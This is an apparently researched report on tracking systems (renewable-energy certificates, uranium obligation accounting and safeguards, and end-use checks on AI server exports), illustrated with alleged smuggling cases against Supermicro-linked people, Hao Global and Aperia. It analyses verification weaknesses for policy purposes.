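If the broker tries to sell the certificates again, the registry blocks the transfer because they are no longer in the broker's account. But the bakery has a real contract with the wind farm and might also claim to run on wind power. Finnish rules prevent this by requiring suppliers and consumers to prove that power is renewable with guarantees of origin. Without any, the bakery has to use the residual mix, which is what remains after subtracting the power that others have claimed with certificates.

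The table shows why the bakery cannot simply use the average for the whole grid.

| | Wind (MWh) | Gas (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 100 | 100 |
| Dairy's claim, with 100 cancelled certificates | 100 | 0 |
| Bakery's claim, using the grid average | 50 | 50 |
| Total claimed with the grid average | 150 | 50 |
| Bakery's claim, using the residual mix | 0 | 100 |
| Total claimed with the residual mix | 100 | 100 |

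With the grid average, the two businesses together claim 50 MWh of wind power that nobody generated. With the residual mix, their claims add up to what the plants produced. If the dairy cancels only 60 certificates, the residual mix contains 40 MWh of wind and 100 MWh of gas, or about 29% wind. This mix applies to the bakery's 100 MWh and to the 40 MWh that the dairy has not covered, so total wind claims are again 100 MWh.

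This only works if everyone without certificates uses the residual mix. But the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which publishes some of the most widely used standards for corporate climate reports, has allowed companies to fall back on a grid average. A proposed revision would end this option, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Where no residual mix is available, companies would have to assume that their unmatched electricity came from fossil fuels.

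### Solar certificates for power used at night

Even when no certificate is counted twice, a buyer may not have been able to use the power it claims. Finnish certificates show the month of production but not the hour, and companies commonly compare their certificates with their electricity use over a whole year. A data centre that draws a constant 10 megawatts uses 240 MWh a day. If a solar farm delivers a steady 20 megawatts for twelve hours a day, the data centre could buy that day's 240 certificates and describe its electricity as 100% renewable, even though the farm produces nothing at night.

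An hourly calculation gives a different result:

matched share = sum over all hours of the smaller of use and certificates ÷ total use.

The data centre uses 10 MWh in each daylight hour, so only 10 of the 20 certificates for that hour count. None count at night, so the matched share is 120 ÷ 240, or 50%.

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) models a data-centre operator that chooses between buying certificates, signing a power purchase agreement (a long-term contract for a plant's output) and generating power on site. The paper calls the gap between consumption and credited generation the timing wedge. In the model, this gap persists even when certificates cover all of a year's consumption, and buying certificates alone leads to essentially no new renewable plants.

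They also compared areas near data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large language models. AI activity increased fossil generation nearby and added the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 power outages a year. On-site generation reversed the effect on power quality, as the model predicts. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of PJM, a large US electricity market. These estimates depend mainly on release dates, because the dates and places of training are generally not public. They measure the effect of AI's demand for power, so they are better evidence that fossil plants met this demand than of what the certificates achieved.

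The other common criticism is that certificates may not add any clean supply. An old hydroelectric dam gets certificates for power it would have generated anyway. Finnish law also allows certificates for plants that already receive public support, so certificate income may not have affected the decision to build those plants.

Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, tested how much companies' reported progress depends on buying certificates. They recalculated the emissions that 206 companies had reported for purchased energy, without the benefit of certificates that would fail three proposed restrictions. The restrictions covered the plant's distance from the buyer, its age, and whether the certificate came with a power purchase agreement. The companies had more than doubled their certificate purchases between their base year,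 typically 2019, and 2022.

With all three restrictions, the companies' combined emission reduction fell from 21% to 17%, and the share that were behind on their climate targets rose from 28% to 50%. A small group would look better under the restrictions because they had replaced doubtful certificates with ones that qualified. The study recalculated reported emissions, but it did not test hourly matching or measure how many new plants the purchases had financed.

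### The dispute over hourly matching

Supporters of annual matching argue that simple rules and wide geographical boundaries make it easier for companies to take part, and that a larger market directs more voluntary capital to clean power, according to the minutes in the GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). Some also object to the idea that a certificate should track physical use. They see the figure as a description of what a company bought, which need not match the electricity that reached its building.

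Meta focuses on matching its total yearly electricity use worldwide with clean power, an approach its head of clean energy attributed to rapidly growing demand from data centres. S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026) reports that the company had contracted 32.2 gigawatts of clean capacity by the end of September, including 10.6 gigawatts in 2026. Annual matching can therefore accompany very large contracts, though these figures don't show how many of the plants would have gone ahead without Meta. Google has chosen the stricter goal of carbon-free power around the clock, and *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes its use of hourly certificates.

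Modelling studies of hydrogen production, which uses large amounts of electricity, suggest that hourly matching limits emissions more reliably than annual matching. *Electrolyzers Bidding in Electricity Markets under Green Hydrogen Regulations and Uncertainty* (2025) reviews several of these studies. In one, by Ricks and colleagues, annual matching consistently led to higher emissions than making hydrogen from natural gas, while hourly matching brought emissions close to zero in areas with little competition for renewable sources. Giovanniello and colleagues found that emissions under annual matching depended heavily on how modellers defined additional supply, while hourly matching kept emissions below those of hydrogen from gas in every case.

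The GHG Protocol's current guidance, from 2015, requires companies to match certificates "as close as possible" to their consumption. In October 2025 the Protocol proposed that large organisations match them by the hour, using certificates for power that could plausibly have reached them. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and existing long-term contracts would remain eligible. Companies without hourly readings could use a standard consumption profile, but an auditor would then be comparing certificates with an estimate. The law firm Linklaters points out in *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* that certificates could become scarce at certain times, such as at night.

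Nearly 1,100 responses arrived by the end of January 2026. Only 22% of all respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents mostly feared that the rule would discourage purchases of clean energy or be difficult to administer and audit. Many of these businesses would bear the cost of the new rule, so the responses are better evidence of how acceptable it is than of how accurate it is.

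In July the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop more than one approach. In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board supported two separate figures, each with its own requirements and permitted claims, but the board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The working group was due to resume in September 2026. A draft of the wider unified standard should go out for consultation in the second quarter of 2027.

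The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has left hourly matching optional for now. But its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation in each hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

### Certificates for chip-hours

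Like electricity, rented computing can be metered at the source and is used as it is produced. A registry could issue one certificate per chip-hour and cancel it after use, which would stop a reseller from selling the same certificate to two customers. However, an electricity certificate records how a plant generated the power, not who consumed it. A dairy's claim to wind power is valid even though some of the wind farm's electricity may have run a bakery's ovens. Likewise, if a reseller cancelled certificates for 1,000 chip-hours in the name of an Indonesian software company, the entry would look the same whether that company or an undeclared customer had used the chips. Adding the exact hour to each certificate would narrow down when the work took place but would not identify the user. ISO considers book and claim unsuitable for tracing the safety of food and medicines, where it matters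 which item reaches which person, as it does for export controls on computing.

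## Uranium in storage accounts: changes of owner without movement

Uranium, unlike electricity on a grid, stays in a known place while traders buy and sell it. A processing plant stores it and keeps an account for each customer, and a sale transfers a quantity from one account to another. Officials can question the plant's operator as well as the trader, and they can send someone to measure the uranium.

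Uranium leaves the mine as an oxide powder (U3O8) in drums. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors depend on, from the natural 0.711% to a few per cent. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel.

### Selling 200 tonnes by book transfer

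Few companies may lawfully keep uranium on their own premises. According to S&P Global's *Platts changes uranium price assessment delivery basis* (2025), sellers therefore usually deliver it by transferring title at a licensed conversion plant in Canada, the United States or France, and spot sales rarely involve any transport.

The trade publication NS Energy reports that the major buyers and sellers all have accounts at the major conversion plants. Some owners have no other connection with the nuclear industry. Yellow Cake, for example, offers investors low-cost exposure to uranium, contracts out its operations and stores its holdings in Canada and France, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

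Suppose a trader has 300 tonnes at a conversion plant and sells 200 of them to an electricity company.

| Account at the plant | Before the sale (tonnes) | After the sale (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 300 | 100 |
| Electricity company | 50 | 250 |
| Other customers | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The trader declares the quantity, the buyer and the plant. It can't sell 400 tonnes, because the plant would find only 300 in the trader's account. The plant declares how much uranium it has, and the customer accounts must add up to that figure. If the plant credited the electricity company without debiting the trader, the accounts would total 2,200 tonnes, but the plant would have only 2,000.

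In the EU, the trader reports the sale to the Euratom Supply Agency, part of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), and the plant reports to the European Commission's inspectors. The agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear material, so companies must submit their purchases, sales, exchanges and loans to it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) points out that under the Euratom Treaty the Commission must ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use. The contract and the stock are therefore covered by one legal system, although they are reported to two offices.

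US plants report to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a government database that receives data from about 420 organisations. It tracks what each site holds and what moves between sites. Some changes of owner between two customers of the same plant are recorded only in the plant's own accounts.

### Codes for a supplier's conditions

Countries that export uranium often attach conditions to its use. Australia's are among the strictest, and *Appendix B*, from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), lists them. Buyers may use the uranium only for peaceful purposes, which excludes weapons, naval reactors and the production of tritium for weapons. They need Australia's consent to pass it to another country, enrich it to 20% or more, or reprocess it after use. They must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

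Officials call these conditions obligations, and an obligation code records which country's conditions apply to a given quantity. According to *Foreign Obligations* (Martyn, 2013), a US site's balance under each code rises with receipts and falls with shipments. When uranium enters the United States, a government agency tells the importing plant which obligations come with it (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2022). The code is the most important information, and as with guarantees of origin for electricity, someone other than the trader sets it.

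A quantity of uranium can carry several codes. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, the product has both Australian and US obligations, and its owner has to comply with both. The codes also apply to material made from the uranium, such as the plutonium that forms in a reactor.

The plants make this difficult because they mix uranium from different customers, and nobody can then tell the batches apart. Accountants therefore use two principles. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* gives the government's official wording of both. Under equivalence, when a batch loses its identity in the plant, an equal quantity of the same kind of material takes over its code. The document compares this with a bank, whose depositors don't expect to get back the same notes they paid in. But a plant may not replace enriched uranium with natural uranium or with depleted uranium,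 which contains even less uranium-235.

Under proportionality, the code applies to the same share of the output as of the input. Suppose an enrichment plant processes 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, 300 of them Australian-obligated, into 134 tonnes of enriched and 866 tonnes of depleted uranium. Australia's conditions then apply to 30% of each product, or about 40 tonnes of the enriched uranium and 260 tonnes of the depleted uranium.

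This arithmetic explains why most of the uranium Australia tracks is a by-product. ASNO's *Annual Report 2023-24* gives a worldwide total of 238,741 tonnes of Australian-obligated material at the end of 2023, 63% of it depleted uranium. Partner countries report their holdings, and ASNO reconciles the figures with them every year. ASNO charges mining companies for this work in advance, and its *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2024) calculates the cost over the 200 years after export.

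### Exchanging obligations between sites

Sometimes a plant has the right amount of uranium but the wrong obligation code. Electricity companies may specify the obligations they want years before delivery, and the plant may not have received uranium with those obligations by the time the fuel is due. It can then exchange codes with another site.

Suppose plant A has 100 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium, and plant B has 100 tonnes of the same type without obligations. They exchange codes on 40 tonnes. Plant A now has 60 obligated tonnes and plant B has 40, so Australia's conditions still apply to 100 tonnes in total. Each plant keeps the uranium it had, so nobody pays for transport or risks an accident during it.

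US sites carried out 817 such exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, according to *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Of these, 92% involved Australian or Canadian obligations. Both sites must report every exchange on a standard form, the one giving up the obligation within one business day and the one receiving it within ten. NMMSS then runs 74 kinds of check for differences between the two reports. GAO found five exchanges in which the sites had given different dates and NMMSS hadn't flagged the difference. All five happened before the database's managers added a check for mismatched dates in 2013. Nearly all the other paired reports agreed.

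Two sites that reported the same false exchange would pass these checks, so NMMSS staff also compare the system's figures with other records. At least once a year, they reconcile each site's obligation balances with the site's own inventory records. They also compare the national totals with those of partner governments, whose accounts a plant would find hard to influence. These governments notify the United States of shipments in advance and keep their own export records.

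Plants can still pass on more of an obligation than they hold. GAO found that 17 of the 169 US sites with obligated material had done so, which left them with negative balances. At 11 of the sites, officials blamed reporting delays. The other six were waiting for incoming shipments to cover the shortfall, much as a biofuel trader may do under RSB's fixed method. One plant assigned too many obligations to its shipments and had a negative balance for 18 months, through three reconciliations. The rules did not specify when a plant could have a negative balance. According to a GAO follow-up, by June 2019 officials had introduced a report that monitors each site's balance and were preparing a handbook.

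Two customers of the same plant can also exchange obligations without any report to NMMSS, and one company told GAO that this happens frequently. The plant's totals remain correct, but an official would have to ask the plant which customer has which code.

European rules are stricter about exchanges between sites. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015), a guide from the industry's trade body, explains that the Euratom Supply Agency and the Euratom safeguards office in Luxembourg must both approve each one. During approval, officials see the contract together with the stock. Exchanges between countries also need the consent of every supplier whose obligations are involved. They were very rare in 2015, partly because the procedure was slow. The association wanted consent to be automatic whenever companies could get the same result by swapping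 ownership and transporting the uranium. That seems reasonable for two plants under equally good inspection, but the change would also save the association's members money.

### The material balance

The codes show which conditions apply to the uranium, but not whether any is missing. That is the job of the IAEA, which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It generally takes no interest in the codes. Its basic calculation applies to a material balance area, a plant or part of one where the operator measures everything that enters and leaves:

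unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a conversion plant starts the year with 2,000 tonnes of uranium, receives 10,000 and ships 9,900. It should have 2,100 tonnes left. If staff measure 2,094, the unaccounted material is

2,000 + 10,000 − 9,900 − 2,094 = 6 tonnes.

Six missing tonnes sound alarming, but a difference of this size may mean nothing. The plant handles uranium in bulk, as powder, liquid and gas. Staff have to weigh it, take samples to find out how much of the weight is uranium, and estimate what is stuck in pipes and filters. Each step introduces some error. If every total in the example has a typical error of 0.1%, the errors are about 2, 10, 9.9 and 2.1 tonnes. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the typical error in the result is

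√(2² + 10² + 9.9² + 2.1²) ≈ 14 tonnes.

The plant could therefore show a difference of 6 tonnes with nothing missing, and in another year it might seem to have gained 10, so a theft of 6 tonnes might go unnoticed. Combining several years helps because random errors partly cancel while a steady loss keeps growing. But even after ten years, a theft of 6 tonnes a year would add up to 60 tonnes against a typical error of about 45. Large plants can't rely on the balance alone, so safeguards also include seals, surveillance and inspections.

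A store of sealed containers is much easier to check. If it starts the year with 500 numbered cylinders, receives 120 and ships 80, it should have 540. If an inspector counts 537, either three cylinders are missing or the records are wrong. Counting has no equivalent of the 0.1% error on a scale, so any difference needs an explanation. This is item accounting, as opposed to bulk accounting. It suits both fuel assemblies and servers, and the Megaspeed case depends on the same kind of balance.

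Item accounting depends on knowing that each item matches its label, since a cylinder filled with sand would still count as one cylinder. Inspectors check serial numbers and seals, and they can measure the contents of a few randomly chosen containers, a method also proposed for checking chips. A broken seal is a reason to look inside. In March 2024, a driver carrying Australian uranium abroad returned from a break to find a seal broken and a container door open. ASNO investigated with the local regulator and found that no uranium was missing.

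Neither kind of accounting can detect a change of owner. When the trader in the first example sells 200 tonnes, the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock all stay the same. An inspector could find all the uranium in place even if half the plant's accounts were in the names of front companies. This matters little for nuclear safeguards, because a new owner can't get the uranium out without a recorded shipment. Rented computing is different, because a customer can use a chip without removing it from the building.

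Outsiders can't judge how well the balances work for Australian uranium. Australian Map's *Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office*, on an anti-nuclear campaign website, accuses ASNO of refusing to publish the size of accounting discrepancies, the countries involved and the explanations given. The site is openly hostile to ASNO, but this criticism is fair if the figures remain secret. Without them, readers can't tell whether the unexplained differences in a total of 238,741 tonnes come to 5 tonnes or 500.

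### The objection about atoms

Critics object that this system doesn't follow the actual uranium. Australia promises that its uranium will not end up in weapons programmes, but once a plant has mixed it with other uranium, some atoms from an Australian mine may go to a customer with no such restriction, while the code stays with an equal quantity elsewhere.

*Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, published by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade in the annual report for 2000–2001, explains that uranium atoms are indistinguishable and that there is no practical way to label them. Australia's safeguards agreements are meant to ensure that Australian-obligated material does not contribute to any military purpose. If some Australian atoms passed through a plant that also supplied a military customer, they would add nothing to the quantity or quality of what that customer received.

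The American tritium programme is a hard test of this answer. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that makes nuclear weapons more powerful. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so the United States has to keep replacing it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation, produces it in one of its reactors, and the Department of Energy requires that the fuel used for this purpose carry no foreign obligations. The country lost its only supplier of unobligated uranium in 2013. In 2014 and 2015, three plants each carried out an obligation exchange on the corporation's behalf to preserve unobligated uranium for tritium, and officials expected one or two more exchanges a year.

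An exchange like this can move a peaceful-use condition from the uranium in one plant to an equal amount in another. The first plant's uranium may then help make tritium for weapons, a use that Australia's conditions expressly forbid. The government's answer is right about quantity, because the exchange creates no extra unobligated uranium. But the claim that foreign uranium contributes nothing is harder to defend. US officials told GAO that the exchanges help postpone the date when the country runs out of unobligated uranium for tritium. Civil reactors can use the obligated uranium, which leaves more unobligated uranium for the military.

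But tracking the atoms would not prevent this. Even if every Australian atom carried a label, American power stations could burn the labelled uranium and leave unlabelled uranium for tritium production. A supplier that objected would have to restrict such exchanges or sell less uranium. The objection therefore counts more against the promise that Australian uranium in no way helps a military programme than against the bookkeeping.

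Governments refuse swaps when they are concerned about where the uranium came from. The World Nuclear Association notes that authorities generally do not let companies exchange the recorded origin of two batches. When the EU and the United States were limiting imports of Russian uranium, the Euratom Supply Agency counted Russian uranium acquired through a swap as a direct purchase, and US rules treated such swaps as a way around the limits. Otherwise a company could have bought cheap Russian uranium, exchanged its origin on paper and sold it as Canadian.

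Under equivalence, two approved data centres could exchange identical processors without changing the number in approved hands. But the swap could hide an undeclared customer at one of them, and because processors have serial numbers, a regulator has less reason to accept an equal quantity in place of the originals.

### Why officials can trust the plants

The system works partly because uranium has to pass through a small number of plants, so a trader's uranium will be at one of a few known sites wherever the trader has its offices. In 2015, companies offered conversion in only five countries and commercial enrichment in seven. Australian uranium that changed jurisdiction for conversion in 2023 went to Canada, the United States or the EU.

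These plants also need a licence to hold uranium. A plant that falsified its reports for one customer would risk its whole business, whereas a trader caught lying could close its office and open another under a new name. Inspectors also have a right to enter the plants and measure the stock, so they don't have to trust the reports. ASNO relies on these inspections when it uses the IAEA's conclusions about each country, alongside its partners' reports and shipping documents.

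Finally, the plant is usually independent of the trader. If the trader claims 300 tonnes and has 100, the plant gains nothing by confirming the claim, and crediting the missing 200 would mean taking them from another customer or inventing uranium that an inspector could not find. This protection is weaker when the plant trades uranium itself. Some owners lend uranium to fabrication plants as working stock, and the plants with negative obligation balances had promised codes to their own customers before receiving them. In those cases the company keeping the accounts also had an interest in what they showed. A cloud company that owns its servers, runs the data centre and reports who uses the chips would have a similar interest in its own records, and no separate custodian could contradict it.

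## Servers sold through pass-through companies: when the papers are false

Uranium in a storage account stays with a licensed plant that usually gains nothing by lying for a trader. With AI servers, the buyer usually chooses the warehouse or data centre, and the seller has to rely on the buyer's end-use statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. A pass-through company signs such a statement while secretly ordering for somebody else.

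A false statement can make a licence seem unnecessary, so the government gets no chance to ask questions before shipment. In late September 2026, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company, with smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the papers allegedly named users in Malaysia and Singapore, where exporters could send such servers without a licence.

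Sellers and officials can also compare the end-use statement with the purchase order, which shows who is buying, and the customs declaration, which describes the goods and their next destination, or visit the site to see the machines. All of these appear in three prosecutions that have reached different stages.

### Company-1 and $2.5 billion of servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales from its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged chain and calls the buyer only Company-1:

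Supermicro, US → Supermicro, Taiwan → Company-1, Southeast Asia → logistics company → buyers in China

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, so the amount that reached China may be smaller. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025.

Company-1 placed the purchase orders and paid for them, but records and messages allegedly misrepresented it as the end user. As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance team stopped some shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the shipments released. False leases then made it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space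 for everything it was buying.

Asking about data-centre space was sensible, because this many servers would need a lot of power. In the Earthmade case, 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need almost 90 megawatts before cooling. Company-1 also bought other models, so the true figure could be quite different, but any landlord or electricity company would remember a customer of that size. Calling one of them would have tested the leases better than getting another signature from Company-1.

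Prosecutors say that site visits failed too, because the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to be storing its servers. The replicas were allegedly meant to deceive Supermicro's auditors in August 2025, and some were allegedly used again in a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports an allegation that one auditor was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense and received pictures of the servers instead of inspecting them.

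The evidence prosecutors describe came from outside the compliance files. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, and the defendants allegedly exchanged encrypted messages about quantities and delivery addresses in China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

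### Hao Global's changing end users

The main facts of the second case are better established because the buyer has admitted guilt. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hao Global had agreed to buy 3,872 H100 and 3,160 H200 chips for $160,815,000, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

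The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a business news outlet, used Hsu's plea agreement and other court papers to reconstruct the sales. The first went as follows:

Lenovo, US → Hao Global, US → Singapore → Hong Kong, for a buyer in Shenzhen

In that October 2024 purchase, Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States. For a second order, 300 boards with 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, he named an AI company in Thailand. Both statements were false. According to court documents, the buyer behind the second order was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong.

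The payments showed this relationship more clearly than the trading documents did. Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hao Global paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. An investigator with both bank records could easily connect the two payments, but Lenovo would have seen only the second.

The shipping papers were also false about the goods and their recipients. In February 2025, BIS agents stopped the first 32 boards of the second order in Atlanta. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that this shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". In May, agents received information about Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, where an undercover agent found workers relabelling them. Investigators say about $50 million of hardware had reached China by then.

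Prosecutors have charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the warehouse shipments. Both have pleaded not guilty. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

### Aperia's 41 sales

The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the investigation in Singapore began with an anonymous tip-off. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three managers of the Aperia group deceived Dell, Supermicro and Asus by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. The accused are Alan Wei, then chief executive; Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer; and Aaron Woon, the head of sales. Singapore Law Watch reports that one of the earlier charges also concerned a promise to Supermicro not to pass the goods to anyone except the authorised recipient or end users.

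At a hearing in March 2025, prosecutors put the value of the alleged offences at more than US$390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) reports that police were investigating 22 people and companies when they charged Lim in April 2026. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges, and their lawyers point to the difficulty of complying with several countries' rules at once, according to a statement in The Straits Times.

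The alleged chain became clearer in November 2026, when prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies where he was a senior manager:

Dell, Supermicro and Asus → Aperia International → Superphi and NJ Global Financial

Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that, according to the charge sheets, the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Police allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of a crime Aperia committed through its statements to its suppliers. Shi and both companies are due in court again on 4 January 2027.

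If Aperia promised to use the servers itself, selling them to two other companies contradicted that promise, wherever the servers went next. The charges are for fraud against the suppliers, so prosecutors don't have to trace a chip to China. They can compare what Aperia told its suppliers with what it sold to its customers, as an auditor compares both sides of a biofuel trader's account. Dell couldn't make that comparison because it couldn't see Aperia's sales.

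Singapore's authorities suspect that many of the servers in the wider case went to Malaysia, but they don't claim that every one contained Nvidia chips. The prices support this caution, since the 917 servers were worth just over US$100 million, or about $110,000 each, well below the $280,000 in the Earthmade case.

### Many papers, one statement

In all three cases the supplier had a file of documents that agreed with each other, or could have agreed.

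| Evidence | Company-1 (allegations and one guilty plea) | Hao Global (guilty plea) | Aperia (allegations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Genuine order for hidden buyers | Genuine order for hidden buyers | Genuine orders, then resale |
| End-use statement | False: Company-1 | False: a US user, then a Thai one | False: an Aperia company |
| Shipping papers | Unmarked boxes hid the servers | False goods and recipients | Not in the reported charges |
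| Premises or visits | False leases, replica servers | Vacant offices | Not in the reported charges |
| Evidence that exposed it | Cameras and messages | Seized shipment, tip and bank records | Anonymous tip-off |

A longer chain of companies adds paperwork but no new information. If Company-1 had ordered through a reseller and a distributor, the reseller would have relied on Company-1's statement and the distributor on the reseller's. Supermicro would have received three matching statements, two of them signed by honest companies.

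If one buyer in ten lies about the end user, and a supplier has three independent checks that each catch half the liars, about 1.4% of the buyers that pass all three are lying. But if the three checks are documents that repeat the buyer's own statement, every liar passes and the share stays at 10%.

In these server sales, the false statement comes from the last declared buyer, and the other companies pass it back towards the manufacturer. Each of those companies can then truthfully say that it asked its customer and kept the answer. With used cooking oil, by contrast, the false paper usually enters at the start of the chain and every later trader copies it.

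Accurate documents can also mislead. In the Earthmade case, a packing list showed the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors allege that soon afterwards one of the conspirators emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had been shipped to China. A record of their arrival in Malaysia could therefore have been accurate but out of date within a few weeks.

Sometimes the goods never enter the declared country, so there is no arrival to record. Nvidia billed 22% of its sales in one quarter to Singapore, but products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of its revenue, according to a minister's statement in The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Such sales can be lawful, but Singapore's customs officers would have had nothing to inspect for most of them.

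### Reading the serial number

If officials find a server in the wrong place, the manufacturer can use its serial number to tell them who first ordered it. BIS investigators allege that the workers near New York covered Nvidia's barcodes as well as its name, so the smugglers apparently knew the servers could be traced.

A list of serial numbers made at the factory cannot show where the servers are now. If a supplier asks the buyer to confirm the numbers, the buyer can copy them from the delivery papers. Photographs are also weak evidence because the buyer chooses what to photograph. Even a visitor who reads the labels may learn little, since the replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly had serial-number stickers too.

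Someone independent of the buyer has to check the machines themselves some time after delivery. An inspector could choose 20 crates at random, have the servers switched on, and compare the number stored in each server's electronics with the one on its label. If half of a large stock were replicas, the chance that all 20 were genuine would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If a tenth were replicas, the chance would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so finding a small diversion takes a larger sample.

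### What a broker owes the authorities

Brokers such as Sun can arrange a sale without appearing as its seller, buyer or exporter. US and EU law both make the exporter responsible for most of the paperwork, but they differ on when a broker has to act.

The US Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, require an exporter to classify the goods, find out whether the shipment needs a licence, apply for one if it does, and file the required export data. A broker that only brings the parties together generally does none of this. Weapons brokers must register with the State Department, but there is no similar register for brokers of commercial AI servers. But anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export as a principal or agent must keep records for five years.

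The US regulations also forbid anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or otherwise service controlled goods while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Knowing includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if someone deliberately avoided the facts. The rule still applies once the goods are abroad, so a Taiwanese broker can break it by arranging a sale of American servers in Malaysia.

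The exporter can be a company other than the manufacturer. Lenovo sold the boards within the United States to Hao Global, a Texas company, which then arranged their export. Hao Global was therefore mainly responsible for finding out whether the export needed a licence, and it was lying about the destination.

EU Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. An exporter needs an authorisation to send listed goods out of the EU, and an application for a single buyer normally has to include an end-use statement. The regulation also covers brokers who arrange sales between two countries outside the EU, such as a broker in Hamburg arranging a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia.

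That broker needs an authorisation only if the authorities have informed it that listed goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If the broker knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs an authorisation. Member states may extend the requirement to brokers that have grounds to suspect such a use. An application must identify the goods' location, the other parties to the deal, and the end user and its exact location.

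The EU duty therefore depends on the final use, while the US prohibition depends on whether someone is breaking the export rules. If the Hamburg broker knew that the Malaysian buyer would pass American servers to a Chinese company for a commercial chatbot, it could be violating US law without having to notify anyone under the EU brokering rule. Neither system requires a broker to report every sale it arranges. To find an undeclared broker, officials usually have to start with the other parties' contracts, messages or payments.

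### Could the sellers have known?

Lenovo and Supermicro both say others deceived them. Under guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a seller may generally accept a customer's statements if nothing about the deal looks suspicious, but it must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning about problems.

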